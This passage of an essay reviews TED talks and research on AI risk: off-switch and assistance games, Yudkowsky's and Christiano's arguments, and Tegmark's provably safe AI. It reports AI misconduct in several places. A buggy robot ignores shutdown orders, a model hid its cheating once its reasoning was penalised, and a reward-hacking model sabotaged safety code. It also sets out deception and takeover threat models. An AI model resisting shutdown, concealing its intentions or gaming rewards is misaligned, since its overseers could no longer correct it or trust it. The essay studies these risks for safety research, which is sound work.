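Russell replied that the paperclip AI has an absurd prior, the set of probabilities it starts with before seeing any evidence. It could become sure of something so wrong only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. He also argued that staying on to observe people is itself an action, so the AI would have a reason to ask permission for that too, unless it were certain that observing was harmless. If its final estimate of human preferences were off by only 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they would achieve by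 themselves.

Yudkowsky answered that the AI will stop asking, even while it still has doubts, once it expects that no further evidence will settle them. He also expected that any learning rule people currently know how to write would end up far from what people value. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the two men disagreed mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong picture that no evidence would correct.

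That seems right, and it shows a limit of the theorem. It doesn't matter much if a robot stops deferring once it has learned what people want, but a robot whose learning has failed badly enough may ignore the off switch when people need it. Russell's 99.9% is reassuring only if the remaining error has small effects, and Bostrom's Midas argument was that a small omission from a goal can have enormous effects.

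### A wrong model of people

A bug could have the same effect. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studied robots that follow Russell's principles but might contain a programming error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games, in which a machine helps a person whose goal it has to work out.) In Carey's example, the robot has a 10% chance of having a plus sign where there should be a minus, which makes it count some terrible outcomes as excellent. When the human orders it to shut down, the order is evidence about her preferences, but the robot interprets all such evidence through the faulty formula and carries on. In 5% of cases, she loses 50 points as a result. She can never gain more than 2, so on average she loses, whatever orders she gives.

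Carey then made the robot obey shutdown orders automatically. The human could now gain an average of 0.9 points. Automatic obedience is close to the law that Anderson suggested and Russell rejected. Russell's example of the five-year-old is a good reason for a robot not to obey everybody, but a rule could require it to obey only authorised adults. Carey identified a harder problem in that a faulty robot might avoid situations where it could receive the order. He recommended a small, simple shutdown module whose code people could check rigorously, in a robot with no incentive to get around it. He thought that researchers could probably design such a system within Russell's framework.

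Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, changed the game to run for 100 rounds. If the human rejects the robot's first proposal by telling it to shut down, the robot can do better by staying on, because she might like its next proposal. Adding a third reply, "wait", fixes this. It lets her reject a proposal without ending the game, so an order to shut down means that she wants the robot off.

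Freedman and Gleave also argued that a household robot that asks permission before it picks up each mug would be safe but useless. A better one would sometimes act without asking but still shut down when told to. They suggested that this looser kind of obedience might be enough to prevent the worst outcomes, but thought it needed more research.

The original theorem also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, drops that assumption. In its example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows which system the deletion code was written for. New code crashes the old system, while old code on the new system just fails to delete the files. If the AI always asks first,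 the best average result is 1 point. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code.

So even a perfectly helpful AI with a perfectly rational user may do best by not asking. In this case the AI could tell the user which code it has, and then deferring would be fine again. But a very capable AI might know far more than it could explain. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less.

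Neth made the most general criticism. Russell's approach starts from the fact that nobody can write down human preferences correctly, but somebody still has to write the robot's prior, which may be just as hard. If people sometimes give misleading answers, the prior determines whether the robot listens to them.

Russell had already answered a similar complaint in Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but people can write down a method that finds it, and that this counts as progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. The comparison is less helpful for checking the answer, because anyone can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, but there is no such test for a machine's picture of what people want.

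### Assistance games and the language models of 2025 and 2026

Russell gave the TED audience two reasons for optimism. The first was that companies have a strong commercial incentive to get people's preferences right early, because a single household robot that found the fridge empty and cooked the family cat would finish the industry. The second was that machines would soon read everything people have written, most of which is about "human beings doing things and other people getting upset about it". This second prediction has held up well, since language models now interpret Bostrom's smile example correctly.

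Developers have mostly not built in this uncertainty, though. The standard way to turn a language model into an assistant includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. This resembles Russell's third principle, because the model learns from human choices. But *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), another paper that Russell co-wrote, pointed out that RLHF doesn't encourage a model to stay unsure about what a user wants. Developers reward single answers that people rate highly, which discourages the model from asking a question first. The model can also earn a reward by fooling its raters.

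*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that this matters for control as well as for helpfulness. If people aren't perfectly rational, a machine has to represent its uncertainty about their preferences explicitly to stay under their supervision, but standard neural networks, according to the paper, give a single prediction. The feedback also hides some of the uncertainty, because people comparing two answers always have to pick one, even when they have no clear preference.

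Laidlaw and colleagues showed that assistance games can work on a much larger scale than before, though not yet in a language model. Their assistant helped people build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plans. There were more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses, whereas earlier studies had used fewer than twenty possible goals. The assistant predicted what the player was building and would do next, then planned its own moves. A simulated player needed an average of 245 building actions when working alone and 179 with the assistant, which built about a quarter of the house.

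Real players rated the assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate that expert. The first assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. This is the behaviour Russell had described on stage, though in a setting where mistakes do little harm.

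The researchers left language models for future work but outlined a possible approach. A model would chat with a simulated user without knowing the user's task, and a second model would judge at the end whether the task was done. The first model would then have a reason to ask questions and no reason to fool the user.

By 2026 researchers were trying parts of Russell's idea. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats a conversation as an assistance game in which the user's intention is hidden. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores each question by how far the reply shifts the model's beliefs towards the user's real goal. It notes that developers still train language models mainly to answer questions, not to judge when to ask them. Both papers are about giving better help, but a model that asks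 sensible questions about a task might still resist being shut down.

Many coding agents built on language models stop and ask before they run a risky command, usually because the software around the model requires permission. That requirement is closer to Anderson's hard-wired law than to Russell's principles.

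## Yudkowsky: no second chance to get it right

Russell believed that engineers could correct the way they design AI. In 2023 Yudkowsky told the TED audience that engineers would run out of chances to do so. He argued that companies will eventually build something smarter than people without understanding it, and that their safety methods will have to work the first time because a failure would kill everyone. He said he had started working on the problem early so that people would be less rushed later, and that he believed he had failed.

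Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022), from his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives most of the reasoning he had no time for on stage.

### Numbers that nobody can read

Yudkowsky began by describing modern AI systems as "giant, inscrutable matrices of floating-point numbers". A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. During training, software measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes the rules the model follows. Engineers can look up any weight, but they can't use it to predict what the model will do in a new situation.

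Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's weights do. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that this wouldn't be enough. If developers caught a model planning to kill people, they still wouldn't know how to build a stronger one that had no such plan. If they trained the model until their detector stopped finding bad thoughts, the training would partly improve the model's thoughts and partly make the bad ones harder to detect.

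OpenAI researchers saw this second effect in 2025. They penalised a model whenever the reasoning it wrote before acting included a plan to cheat on a programming task. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote about it.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, wrote the most detailed reply to *AGI Ruin*. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he called Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability and mostly ignorant of the field. Researchers have since made progress, but in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), Kraus still described chatbots as "fundamentally opaque".

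Yudkowsky then predicted that companies racing to scale up these systems would eventually produce one smarter than humanity. He said nobody can calculate when, but guessed that it would take at most two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Yudkowsky said that rewarding a model for answers that people or other AI systems approve of, as in RLHF, doesn't produce a mind that will still want nice things once it is smarter than its trainers. He didn't explain why on stage, but *AGI Ruin* gives several reasons.

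People make predictable mistakes when they judge answers. A model that learns exactly what earns their approval will learn to exploit those mistakes, and a powerful enough model could get more reward by deceiving its judges or taking control of the reward.

Yudkowsky also argued that training a system towards a goal doesn't give it that goal. Evolution selected people only for passing on their genes. It gave them hunger, lust and a desire for status, which served that purpose well enough for a very long time. Then people invented contraception and could satisfy their lust without having children.

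His third reason is that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than bad goals. If a model has a false belief about the world, some of its predictions will fail and training will correct it, but a bad goal may never cause an error in training. Suppose a model's goal is to make its users look satisfied, and in every training example the users who look satisfied are also the ones it has helped. Those examples can't distinguish this goal from the goal of helping users, so training can't correct it. Yudkowsky concluded that a model's abilities will carry over to new situations further than its good behaviour will.

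Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison than evolution, because developers can choose what to select for and check the results as they go. If humans had been bred to be friendly and to accept correction, he thought they would quite likely keep those traits across the whole present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme, the traits might last until far beyond present human abilities. He still expected them to break down eventually, so he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how far such training could be trusted.

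An experiment Anthropic reported in November 2025 supports both men's arguments. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also started doing things that nobody had rewarded. In 12% of trials, it tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. When the researchers used RLHF to correct it, the model behaved well in ordinary chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. This is the kind of failure Yudkowsky described, in which approval improves behaviour only in situations like those in training.

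But the researchers also found a remedy. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it kept cheating, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. They found both the problem and the remedy by experimenting on a model too weak to do much harm, as Christiano had said researchers could.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky told listeners that they didn't have to believe his exact predictions, only doubt that things would go well on "the first really serious, really critical try". By this he meant the first time people run an AI capable of killing everyone. That AI would differ in important ways from the weaker systems on which developers had tested their methods, and if those methods failed, nobody would be left to improve them.

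Yudkowsky expected people to solve alignment if they had unlimited time and retries. In *AGI Ruin* he guessed that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would let them build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He would have accepted even a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Part of Yudkowsky's argument is true by definition. If AI ever becomes able to kill everyone, some system will be the first that can, and if it does, there won't be another try. The claim that tests on weaker systems will reveal too little about that first system needs an argument.

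*AGI Ruin* gives three arguments that there will be no second chance. First, some problems, such as an AI behaving well to deceive its developers, appear only in very capable systems. If deception emerges after about half of all alignment problems have appeared, the rest will first appear in systems that may already be hiding them. Second, an AI can't seriously consider taking over until it has a real chance of succeeding. Developers could give a weaker system a fake chance and train it not to try, but Yudkowsky expected that training to fail in a much smarter system. Third, if abilities rise suddenly, many safeguards could fail at once.

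Christiano agreed that people have to get the critical try right, and that they would have very little chance of controlling an extremely powerful unaligned AI. But he accused Yudkowsky of moving from this to a different claim, that people can't learn anything about alignment from earlier failures. Yudkowsky had in fact written that weaker systems can provide "all sorts of information". They disagree about how much of that information will still apply to more powerful systems.

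Christiano expected much of what researchers learn from weaker systems to apply to superintelligent ones, because developers keep training as abilities gradually rise rather than leaping from one to the other. Before any AI could invent a technology that wiped people out, slightly weaker ones would have produced slightly less impressive inventions. By the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up work on alignment.

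He added that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, everyone may die, but if they succeed, they can see and study the problems that come after it. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's halfway argument, because the later problems stay hidden only until deception is solved.

Christiano still wasn't confident that people would succeed. Companies can build profitable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to learn from experiments before it is too late. He thought this made the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not much harder scientifically.

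Progress could also be gradual for years and then jump. In the discussion of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, one participant suggested that AI might learn to generate much better training data than people have written, and then go quickly from doing research to being superintelligent. Yudkowsky's example in *AGI Ruin* was AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, which surpassed human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can score millions of games without help, and much of what a superintelligence would need to learn can't be scored so easily.

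### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky said he couldn't predict how a conflict with a smarter AI would go, just as he couldn't predict how a listener would lose to Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. He could predict who would win but not the moves, because if he knew where Stockfish would move, he could play as well as it does.

The analogy is a response to people who won't worry until somebody describes exactly how an AI would defeat humanity. A person can correctly predict the result without knowing any of the moves. But the analogy assumes two things that Yudkowsky has to establish separately.

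One assumption in Yudkowsky's chess comparison is that AI and people will be in conflict. Stockfish's programmers built it to beat its opponent, and in chess one player's win is the other's loss. An AI that wanted what people want would have no reason to work against them, so this part of the case depends entirely on his argument about training.

The other is that the gap in ability will be large. Chess ratings show how much this matters. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is:

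1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

In the Elo rating system, a lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. An AI only slightly better than people at strategy might therefore lose. In *Ant Aligned Humans*, Conitzer compares superintelligence to humans as ants would see them, and suggests that people who propose ways to align it may be picturing a much smaller gap in intelligence.

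Chess also gives both sides equal pieces. A strong player can beat Stockfish if the engine starts without its queen, and people would start with control of the power stations, the factories and the computers that the AI runs on. Kraus similarly argued that intelligence isn't the same as power. Companies could guard their models and laboratories better, and could use cheaper AI systems to check a powerful one's messages for signs of a plot. These measures would help most against an AI that is only moderately superhuman.

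After the talk, Anderson asked for one or two ways an AI might destroy humanity. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine sending the design for an air conditioner back to the 11th century. The builders might follow it perfectly and still be surprised by the cold air, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature. Similarly, an AI might use facts about the world that people haven't discovered. He mentioned extreme persuasion, since nobody fully understands the brain, and biotechnology far beyond what people can make. This argument explains why he couldn't give a precise forecast, but it also makes his view hard to test, because he can answer an objection to any scenario by saying that the AI would find a better one.

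Anderson then asked why an AI would want to hurt anyone, since it has no envy or anger. Yudkowsky answered with a version of Bostrom's point that resources are useful for almost any goal. If an AI wants even one thing it can never have enough of, it will keep using more material and energy, and people could die as a side effect. It might also kill them to stop them from building a rival. An AI with a modest goal wouldn't have the first reason to kill people, but it might still have the second.

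### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made this case to general readers in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a prediction about superintelligence built with anything like current methods and understanding. The book calls for a worldwide halt, as Yudkowsky did in his talk.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives more space than the talk did to how an AI's goals go wrong. Alexander (2025), in *Book Review*, retells its story of Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent, locks people in cages and makes them chat happily with it all day. With one minor complication, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills everyone. With another, it prefers strings of nonsense to any conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a real AI's goals would have many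 complications like these, which nobody could predict from what its developers rewarded.

In *More Was Possible*, Collier replied that real chatbots have failed for very understandable reasons. They flatter people because flattery keeps people using them. They learn from human writing, which is full of human values, and developers have made openly hostile behaviour very rare. Collier agreed that today's fixes might not work on more capable systems, but objected that the book uses chatbots' faults as evidence and leaves out the fixes. She pointed out that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand.

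*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents the first critical try as a gap between "Before", when an AI can't kill everyone, and "After", when it can. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, compares testing an AI to deciding whether a colleague called Bob should become dictator of a country. You could first make him the pretend dictator of a town, but he would know that the townspeople could still beat him up and take the job away. His good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

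Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, disagreed that there would be only one chance. In the debate under his *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he described a long series of AIs, each called Bob. The early ones do an intern's work, later ones manage teams, and others perhaps run a real town and then a province. For the book to be right, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak expected failures that grew over time. If people ignored them all, he wrote, they would have missed many chances, not just one.

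Some commenters answered that hidden failures could remain even after developers fixed every visible one. An AI that meant to take over would have a good reason to hide this while it could still lose. One commenter wanted developers to prove their methods on easier problems first, such as getting current models to almost never lie in their reasoning or delete a user's code. He also suggested testing whether they could completely understand GPT-2 Small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 with only about 124 million weights.

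Another commenter made a more relevant point. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of surroundings makes a method fail only if the change matters. Yudkowsky and Soares have a good candidate for such a change, because an AI that could win a rebellion has a reason to rebel that a weaker one lacks. But we can't infer from this how often good behaviour learned earlier would survive the change.

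Reviewers also disagreed about whether the argument needs AI to improve suddenly. Collier thought it did, and complained that the book spends only two sentences on the idea. Yudkowsky said it didn't, and strictly he was right, because slow progress would also lead to a first system capable of killing everyone. But the slower the progress, the more that system would resemble the last one people had tested safely, so how confident he can be depends a great deal on whether progress is sudden.

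The jump is large in the book's story, where an AI called Sable becomes dangerous during a single sixteen-hour run because a new technique makes it far smarter when it uses more chips. Alexander, who put the chance of AI catastrophe below 25%, complained that the technique seemed to exist only to make the plot work. Kraus found it implausible that a company would do no real safety testing on an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Sable can. In *Book Review*, Mowshowitz accepted the book's title but added "probably" before "dies".

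Yudkowsky returned to the argument in May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, which uses space probes to show that practice and repairs don't remove the need to get some things right the first time. NASA's Viking 1 Mars lander could accept new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its battery and accidentally overwrote the program that pointed its antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. NASA also lost the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapour had leaked past a valve during eleven months in space. Its engineers had experience from earlier missions and could test parts on Earth, but no test had reproduced those conditions for that long.

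Both cases show that people can learn a great deal beforehand and still not learn enough, but not that a first try will almost certainly fail. NASA's first Mars lander, Viking 1, touched down safely and worked for six years. But its engineers understood the physics and had designed every part themselves, whereas AI developers still can't explain most of what their models' weights do.

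## Tegmark: building only what can be proved safe

Yudkowsky argued that AI developers would have to get their first critical try right and probably wouldn't. Tegmark had warned about superintelligence at TED in 2018, and by October 2023 he thought AGI might be only a few years away. At TED AI that month, he proposed that people could get it right by running a powerful system only after a mathematical proof had shown it to be safe. Less than two months later, he repeated the argument in a talk called *Provably Safe AI* (2023).

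### Why testing isn't enough

AI companies test new models for dangerous behaviour. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems*, the paper behind the talk, that passing such tests is necessary for safety but doesn't guarantee it. A model that passes may still have problems that the tests missed.

Testing an addition program on every pair of 64-digit binary numbers would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years at a billion pairs a second, because there are 2<sup>128</sup> pairs. A proof can cover every pair at once by showing that the program always handles a column of digits and its carry correctly.

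Gaps in testing often do little harm in ordinary software, because users rarely run into the untested cases, but a system smarter than its testers could search for them. Tegmark therefore wanted harm to be impossible, not just unlikely. He argued that no AI, however intelligent, can break the laws of physics or prove something false.

Tegmark and Omohundro called building provably safe systems the only path to controllable AGI. They relied on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of its safety exists, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a powerful AI may find it. That is right in principle, but the shortest proof could be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one doesn't show that a system has a flaw. Some flaws might also be too obscure for even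 a superintelligence to find.

### A trusted checker for an untrusted AI

Tegmark's method is a form of formal verification, which means proving mathematically, with a proof that software can check, that a program meets a written specification. It has three steps:

1. People write the specification, an exact statement of what the tool must and must not do.
2. A powerful AI writes the tool and a proof that the tool meets the specification.
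3. A short program that people understand and trust checks the proof. If the proof fails, nobody runs the tool.

People don't have to read the tool or the proof, either of which may be very long. They also don't have to trust the AI that wrote them, because even a hostile AI can't get a false proof past a correct checker. This is the main attraction of the idea. It doesn't require anyone to read a model's weights or be sure of its goals, which Yudkowsky worried nobody could do.

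Tegmark's proposal depends on proofs being easier to check than to find. He compared this to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. Each line of a formal proof has to be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A checker goes through the lines one by one, so a proof that is twice as long takes about twice as long to check. Somebody looking for a proof has to choose what to write at every step. If there are just two options per step, there are 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, candidate proofs of 100 steps, but checking any one takes only 100 steps. The checker can also be a short program. One for Metamath, a language for writing proofs, is about 300 lines of Python.

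A good search skips most possibilities. If an AI can split the 100-step problem into two 50-step halves and solve each separately, it considers about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> possibilities instead of 10<sup>30</sup>. AI had already learned to search the huge number of possible games of Go, and by 2022 a system from Meta could prove 82.6% of Metamath's theorems. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to transform theorem proving soon.

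For tasks where an AI can't write the tool directly, they proposed training a neural network on examples. Another AI would then study the network and rewrite what it had learned as an ordinary program, which is easier to verify. They argued that neural networks are uniquely good at learning, but that once a network has found a good method, ordinary software can carry it out just as efficiently.

### The addition demonstration

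Tegmark demonstrated this plan on stage, using addition as the example. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark co-wrote, explains how it worked.

The researchers trained a small recurrent neural network to add two binary numbers. This type of network reads its input piece by piece and keeps a few numbers in memory as it goes. This one read a column at a time, from the right, and needed to keep only two numbers in memory. When the researchers plotted 10,000 of its memory states, the points fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can record two binary digits, which turned out to be the digit to write in the current column and the digit to carry to the next.

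The researchers' software then listed how each new column moved the network from one cluster to another, and searched for the shortest formulas that gave the same results. It produced a Python program with two rules. Write 1 if an odd number of the three digits (two from the column and one carried) are 1s. Carry 1 if at least two of them are. This is how the program adds 3 and 3, which are both 11 in binary:

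| Column, from the right | Digits | Carried in | Write | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is 110 in binary, or 6. The researchers could now see that the network had rediscovered the method children learn at school.

Finally, they used Dafny to prove the program correct. Tegmark said in December that the proof covered "any numbers whatsoever", but the one in the paper covers only numbers with ten binary digits, from 0 to 1,023. There are 1,048,576 possible pairs, and a laptop could test them all in seconds. The demonstration therefore shows how the method works, but not yet why anyone would need it. The researchers also translated the program into Dafny and wrote the proof annotations by hand, though they hoped to automate both steps.

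The program's answers also have only ten binary digits, so it drops any carry from the last column, and 1,023 + 1 comes out as 0. Dafny accepts this because the specification defines addition the same way. Computers often do arithmetic like this on purpose, so it isn't a bug, but it would surprise anyone who thought the proof covered ordinary addition.

### Hardware that runs only proved code

Proving one program safe doesn't stop someone else from running a dangerous one. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore wanted chips that would run a program only if it came with a valid proof that it met the required specification. They called such programs proof-carrying code, a term from the 1990s.

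They applied the same idea to other machines. In one example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under the proposal, the design software would produce only designs it could prove safe, and neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety. The plan would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then cover AI chips and the factories that make them. Chips could also require a constant supply of digital tokens that soon expire, so that a regulator could shut down an AI system by withholding them.

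### Specifying "does no harm"

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and even a simple specification is easy to get wrong. Suppose you want a program that sorts a list of numbers, and you specify that the output must be in increasing order. A program that ignores the list and always prints 1, 2, 3 meets that specification. You also have to specify that the output must contain the same numbers as the input.

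With that addition, the specification for sorting is complete, but nobody knows how to write a complete one for "does no harm". This is Bostrom's Midas problem again. A proof doesn't solve it, because a program can provably meet a faulty specification in a way that the people who wrote the specification would hate.

Tegmark and Omohundro replied that there is plenty to prove in the meantime. For example, it is easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and proving this would help stop criminals from stealing powerful AI systems. This is a good reason to start work, but a specification can leave out a lot. An AI that talked an employee into handing over a password, as Bostrom imagined, would have valid credentials. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AGIs to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and warned against giving small groups control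 over anything that could cause a catastrophe.

A better reply is to build tools with narrow jobs. In a later talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark imagined that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station. He said people would ask Bengio to write the method as a program, which they would then verify, rather than put him in the cockpit. Engineers can say fairly exactly what a rocket's steering program should do, but not what an assistant that answers any question and works on any project should do, and such assistants are what the leading companies are selling.

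### Proofs about models of the world

Another objection is that a proof applies to a mathematical description of the world, which may be wrong. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which Russell and Tegmark co-wrote, had already raised this problem. Engineers know exactly how a computer running an ordinary program should behave, but they only partly know the surroundings in which a robot will work. The paper suggested proving that a system acts correctly given the information it has. This is more practical, but a robot that meets this standard could still hurt somebody if its information is bad.

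Even computer chips don't always match their descriptions. Tegmark and Omohundro mentioned an attack in which someone hides an extra capacitor, which stores electric charge, in a chip's design. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. A proof about the chip's intended logic wouldn't cover this added component. They suggested protecting the factories and designing chips that are easier to inspect, and listed the gap between hardware and its mathematical description among the problems still to solve.

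Some researchers thought the idea was hopeless. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who pointed out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics changes. He doubted that anyone could prove that an AGI would keep its original goal, except for an imaginary design that needed an impossible amount of computing. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) argues that checking a specification for a machine in the physical world would require a complete physical model of that world. It concludes that "to a significant extent we will simply have to take our chances".

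*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote with other researchers, answers that the model has to cover only the effects that matter to the specification, and that it can exaggerate the dangers where they are uncertain. Engineers trying to prove that a drone will stay out of an airport's airspace, for instance, can assume that the wind might blow in any direction at up to 100 kilometres an hour, instead of predicting it. The proof then holds for any wind up to that speed.

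This is convincing for drones, whose physics people understand well. It is much less convincing for an AI that talks to people, because the model would have to cover what they might do after reading the AI's answers. In either case, the proof rules out harm only if the model is right, which is weaker than what Tegmark promised on stage.

### Networks that may not become programs

Tegmark and Omohundro agreed that language models look "far too messy" to verify easily. They wanted to replace the models with verified programs, but it isn't clear that this is possible for large networks.

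Michaud and colleagues tried their method on 62 simple tasks, all of which a small network had learned to do perfectly. It extracted a correct program for 32 of them. It could handle addition in binary but not in base 3. It also failed to extract a rule for reporting whether 0s or 1s had been more common so far, because the network tracked this with continuously varying quantities instead of separate clusters. GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to write programs directly from examples, solved 30 tasks, and the two methods together solved 43.

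These networks were tiny and held at most 81 numbers in memory, whereas a large language model has billions of weights. Some of what such a model can do, like noticing sarcasm, may be impossible to write as a short program. Tegmark replied in December that the great majority of a language model's weights probably store facts rather than methods. If so, developers could move the facts into a database and verify only the much smaller part that does the reasoning.

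In the later talk, he also conjectured that smarter networks can put more of their knowledge into code. Cats can't write programs, people can write down a modest part of what they know, and a superintelligence might manage much more. If he is right, the problem gets easier as AI improves. But Tegmark and Omohundro admitted that an AI might have to be an AGI before it could do this for itself, which some researchers think would be too late. The two hoped that tools for studying networks from outside could do it sooner.

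Another approach, which Tegmark and Omohundro suggested, is to leave the unreadable network as it is, make the AI supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe, and block any action whose proof fails. People wouldn't have to understand the network, but they would still have to specify which actions are safe.

### The machine-checked proofs of 2026

Tegmark's forecast about theorem proving has come true. In the later talk, he reported that AI systems given only a specification could write the program and its proof for 82% of test problems in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, another language with a proof checker. When people supplied the program, AI could prove it correct 96% of the time, up from 68% a year earlier.

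Much larger proofs followed in 2026. That September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and relied on a great deal of earlier mathematics. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude took 11 days to write out every step in 13 million lines of Lean.

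Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reported that 1,000 agents had proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long as the first. People gave the agents a list of 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with 47 smaller results from the first proof and a one-sentence sketch of the usual approach. They also put one agent in charge of dividing the work among the other 999, but no researcher directed the agents during the run.

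The company Axiom Math took on an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages and was written by around 100 mathematicians. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work began with a blueprint of the argument, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have put online in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

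The agents' work revealed 34 notable places where the proof had to depart from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. This is good evidence for Tegmark's view that a small checker can be more reliable than expert readers.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from Anthropic's result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true. The result matters for Tegmark's argument because AI wrote a proof that people can trust even though it is far too long for anyone to read.

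The specification problem is as open as it was in 2023. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians have agreed on what it says for centuries. Anthropic still used a separate program to confirm that the statement Claude had proved matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean, because a correct proof of a slightly different statement would not have counted as a proof of the theorem. No library has an agreed statement of "does no harm" against which a safety proof could be checked in the same way.

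Anthropic also controlled its 1,000 agents without using proofs. Martin wrote that each agent worked in a sealed-off environment without internet access, that a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and that a monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. Tegmark thought guardrails of this kind would fail against a superintelligence.

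## Speakers who saw the main danger elsewhere

Despite many disagreements, Bostrom, Harris, Russell, Yudkowsky and Tegmark all treated superintelligence as the danger to prepare for. Other TED speakers thought people should worry about something else, or worry less. In 2016 the software engineer Grady Booch was arguing about machines that existed only in books and films, but by 2023 the sceptics could point to chatbots that millions of people were already using.

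### Booch's answer to Bostrom

Booch, a chief scientist at IBM, was working on a problem for NASA's planned mission to Mars. Radio signals take 13 minutes on average to get there, so mission control in Houston couldn't help the crew in an emergency. Booch thought a reasonable solution was to put mission control inside the spacecraft, as an AI much like HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "but without the homicidal tendencies".

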